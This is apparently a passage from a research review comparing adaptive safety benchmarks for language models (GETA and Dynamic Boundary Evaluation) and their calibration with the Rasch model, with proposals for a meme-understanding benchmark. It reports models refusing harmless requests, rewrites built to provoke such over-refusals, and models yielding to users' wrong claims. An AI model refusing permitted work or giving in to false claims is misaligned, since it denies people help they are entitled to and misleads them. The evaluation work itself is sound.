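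In one example, GPT-3.5 has to name the virtue or vice shown by a boy who stays home from a dance, an item with a difficulty of 0.74. The model's ability estimate rises to 1.51 after that round, so the generator writes harder items, including one with a difficulty of 1.28. The estimate then falls slightly, and the next item shown is easier.

Jiang and colleagues say that about 150 items are enough to assess a model. But in a full run of the procedure above, the generator writes 8,000 items and all eight models answer them. GETA's final score therefore depends on few items, but the whole test still takes a lot of computation.

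To check validity, the researchers compared GETA's results with those from safety leaderboards, unseen items from the same sources, and items from other sources. The figures in the table are correlations rescaled from 0 to 1, so 0.5 presumably means no correlation.

| Version | Leaderboards | Same sources | Other sources | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.793 | 0.875 |
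| Generator without retraining | 0.866 | 0.949 | 0.790 | 0.868 |
| Fixed bank, GETA's estimators | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.859 |
| Ordinary adaptive testing | 0.643 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.759 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary adaptive testing comes from the estimators. Adding the generator raises the overall figure by less than two points and lowers the figure for items from other sources. With only eight models, differences this small could be due to chance. The evidence supports GETA's way of estimating ability more than its generation of new items, at least for models of that period.

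In the social bias tests, LLaMA-2-7B came last of the eight models on the static items but first in GETA, ahead of the much larger LLaMA-2-70B. Jiang and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the smaller model's responses were biased, compared with 81 per cent of the larger one's. They suggest that the larger model follows instructions too readily and picks an answer even when both options are biased. If so, the score reflects how readily a model follows instructions as well as its values.

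The published scores do not form a lasting scale either. Jiang and colleagues rescaled them to give the best of the eight models 1 and the worst 0, so adding a ninth model could change every model's score. They leave multimodal models to future work.

### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation: a bank that grows when needed

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues keep a fixed bank of items and add to it only when a model is too strong or too weak for them. They build separate banks for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following instructions, and sticking to a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one.

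Instruction following is the clearest example of how to change an item's difficulty. Each item combines a simple task with up to three constraints. A model might always be able to describe a bakery, but succeed only half the time if the description must have exactly 40 words and no commas. A program checks the constraints, so this category needs no judge model. For over-refusal, a language model rewrites harmless requests to include features that tend to trigger refusals, such as the word "kill" in a question about weeds.

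For each category, the researchers generated 500 items at random and gave them to nine open reference models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each item up to 40 times. At a true pass rate of 50 per cent, 40 trials give a standard error of about eight percentage points. The researchers kept an item if at least one reference model passed it between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, which left 183 to 416 items per category. They then fitted the Rasch model to the pass rates.

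A new model begins with five items of varied difficulty, then receives the most informative remaining item each time, again with 40 trials. The test ends when the estimate has almost stopped changing, or after 50 further items. If the estimate stays more than half a unit outside the range of the reference models, the software searches for new items.

The search gives each candidate item the reward

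*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|,

where *p* is the target's pass rate. An item that the target passes half the time earns 1, one that it passes 90 per cent of the time earns 0.2, and one that it always passes or always fails earns nothing. The software favours tasks and constraints that have earned high rewards, adds constraints when items are too easy, and removes them when they are too hard. After it has found about 50 suitable items, the nine reference models answer them too. Their answers fix the difficulty of the new items on the existing scale, and the software then recalculates the target's ability.

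### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues first ran the search on the nine reference models themselves. For over-refusal, each model's predicted pass rate on the items found for it averaged between 48 and 61 per cent, close to the intended 50. For instruction following, the range was 35 to 56 per cent. Stronger models received harder items in every category, with correlations of at least 0.90. The search was least accurate for refusing harmful requests, where one model had a predicted pass rate of 83 per cent on items meant to be at its boundary.

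They then tested five models from families outside the reference group. The table shows the models' abilities, estimated from the whole bank. The percentages are calculated from those abilities and give the chance of passing an item of difficulty zero, which a reference model of average ability would pass half the time.

| Model | Answering harmless requests: ability | Chance of passing (%) | Following instructions: ability | Chance of passing (%) |
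|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.46 | 61 | 0.18 | 54 |
| granite-4.1-8b | −0.54 | 37 | 0.56 | 64 |
| phi-4 | −0.25 | 44 | −0.83 | 30 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −1.18 | 24 | 0.37 | 59 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | −2.20 | 10 | 1.38 | 80 |

Falcon was the best at following instructions and by far the most likely to refuse a harmless request. The reasoning version of phi-4 followed instructions better than the ordinary version but also refused harmless requests more often. The gap in instruction following between the two versions is probably larger than measured, because a length limit cut off 49 per cent of the reasoning version's responses in that category, and truncated responses passed less often.

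The adaptive estimates were less precise than their small standard errors suggest. The shortened test estimated granite's ability on instruction following at 0.06, compared with 0.56 from the whole bank. Adding new items raised Falcon's whole-bank estimate on the same skill from 1.38 to 1.76, although the reported standard error was only about 0.03. That standard error doesn't include uncertainty in the items' difficulty.

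### Cost and failed assumptions

Calibrating one category takes 180,000 responses (9 reference models × 500 items × 40 trials). Wang and colleagues saved an average of 15 per cent by dropping an item after 14 trials if each reference model had either always passed or always failed it. Testing a new model within the bank's range takes at most 55 items, or 2,200 responses. Extending the bank by 50 items takes another 18,000 responses from the reference models, not counting the search for those items.

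The method relies on the reference models covering new models' range of abilities. But in seven of the 20 combinations of new model and category, the whole-bank estimate lay outside the reference range, even though the new models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters. Much larger models would probably fall outside it more often.

The software can also fail to search for new items when they are needed. For resisting a user's wrong claims, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had an estimate of 3.13 on the whole bank, well above the reference maximum of 2.18. Its final estimate on the shortened test was 1.78, which would not have triggered a search. Wang and colleagues searched anyway, and the estimate from the whole bank and the new items was 2.96.

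Under the Rasch model, an item's difficulty should not depend on which suitable models are used to calibrate it. To test this, the researchers left out each reference model in turn. The order of the items barely changed, and the omitted model's estimated ability moved by at most 0.08 units. But the typical change in an item's difficulty was 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as chance would produce if the Rasch model were correct, and in every category at least one item moved by more than ten units. The scale is therefore much more reliable for placing a model using many items than for measuring the difficulty of a single item.

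The Rasch model also assumes that all items discriminate equally well. Spagliardi and colleagues reject this assumption for safety benchmarks, where they found some items separate safe from unsafe models much more sharply than others. Wang and colleagues compared the Rasch model with more complex ones by hiding a tenth of the pass rates and predicting them from the rest. The Rasch model predicted best in three categories, but the three-parameter model better predicted pass rates on refusing harmful requests.

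These findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues had only nine reference models to estimate the extra parameters from, and the more complex statistical models fitted the visible data better but predicted the hidden data worse. Spagliardi and colleagues had between 29 and 82 models per benchmark. The Rasch model's success in the smaller experiment is a reason to use it with a small panel, but it is weak evidence that the items discriminate equally.

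### Looking for the boundary instead of lower scores

AdamMeme keeps searching as long as each rewrite lowers the target's score, while Dynamic Boundary Evaluation looks for items that the target passes about half the time. Suppose that a model correctly explains the shelf meme 95 per cent of the time with the caption "Freedonians steal everything", 50 per cent of the time with "The Freedonian tour bus just left", and 2 per cent of the time with "Closed for the afternoon". A search for low scores would select the last caption, even though its information value is only about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the tour bus caption. Its pass rate may be so low because it no longer accuses anyone.

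Aiming for a 50 per cent pass rate removes the incentive to make a meme incomprehensible. However, an item will also have a pass rate near 50 per cent if its caption is so ambiguous that the target reads it as an accusation half the time, or if the judge's verdict is close to random. The search would reward such an item as highly as a good test of understanding.

The reference models can help detect items that have no right answer, because all of them would pass such an item at roughly the same rate, instead of the stronger models passing more often as they should on a sound item. The Rasch model cannot represent an item like this, because it assumes that all items separate stronger from weaker models equally well. Researchers would therefore have to check separately how well each item fits and discard those that fit worst.

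Searching for low scores still helps a developer find serious failures to fix, but it is a poor way to decide which of two models is better. Critics objected to searching for one model's mistakes for the same reason.

### What a version for memes would need

Neither GETA nor Dynamic Boundary Evaluation checks that an item is still harmful, so people would need to check the items in a meme bank before calibration. Otherwise, the software could record a rewrite that is no longer harmful as a very difficult item. One warning sign would be strong models failing the item more often than weak ones.

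Harmless memes would need a separate scale. Of the five new models, Falcon had the highest ability to refuse harmful requests and the lowest ability to answer harmless ones, so averaging the two would hide its tendency to refuse.

The target would also have to answer each item several times with some randomness. AdamMeme tests its targets at temperature 0, so the pass rate for a single meme would usually be close to 0 or 100 per cent. Repetition would not correct a judge that consistently misreads a meme. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own judge. They avoid it in instruction following by checking answers with a program, but no simple program can check an explanation of a joke.

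AdamMeme's rewritten captions cannot go on a common scale until a reference panel of multimodal models has answered them too. Each caption was written for one target, and a single model's answer does not show whether the caption is hard or the model is weak. The 1,577 original memes, which all targets share, would be a natural starting bank. Nine models answering each of those memes 40 times would produce about 568,000 explanations for a judge to grade.

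A single difficulty scale may also fit poorly. To explain a meme, a model may have to identify a person in the picture, know a stereotype and infer what the caption implies, and models may differ in which of these steps are hard for them. AdamMeme's results suggest that they do, since disability was the hardest category for Step-1v and the easiest for QwQ. Separate scales for each category might help, but one meme about race may be hard because of the picture and another because of the stereotype.

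Researchers could test this by hiding some of the pass rates, as Wang and colleagues did, and checking whether statistical models with several dimensions predict them better. Nine reference models are probably too few for a fair test, because in that experiment the statistical models with two or three dimensions predicted much worse than the Rasch model in every category. A panel of 77 language models, each answering the 1,577 memes once, would need about 121,000 explanations, far fewer than nine models answering each meme 40 times. The larger panel would show more clearly whether the memes form one scale, but less clearly whether a particular failure was due to chance.
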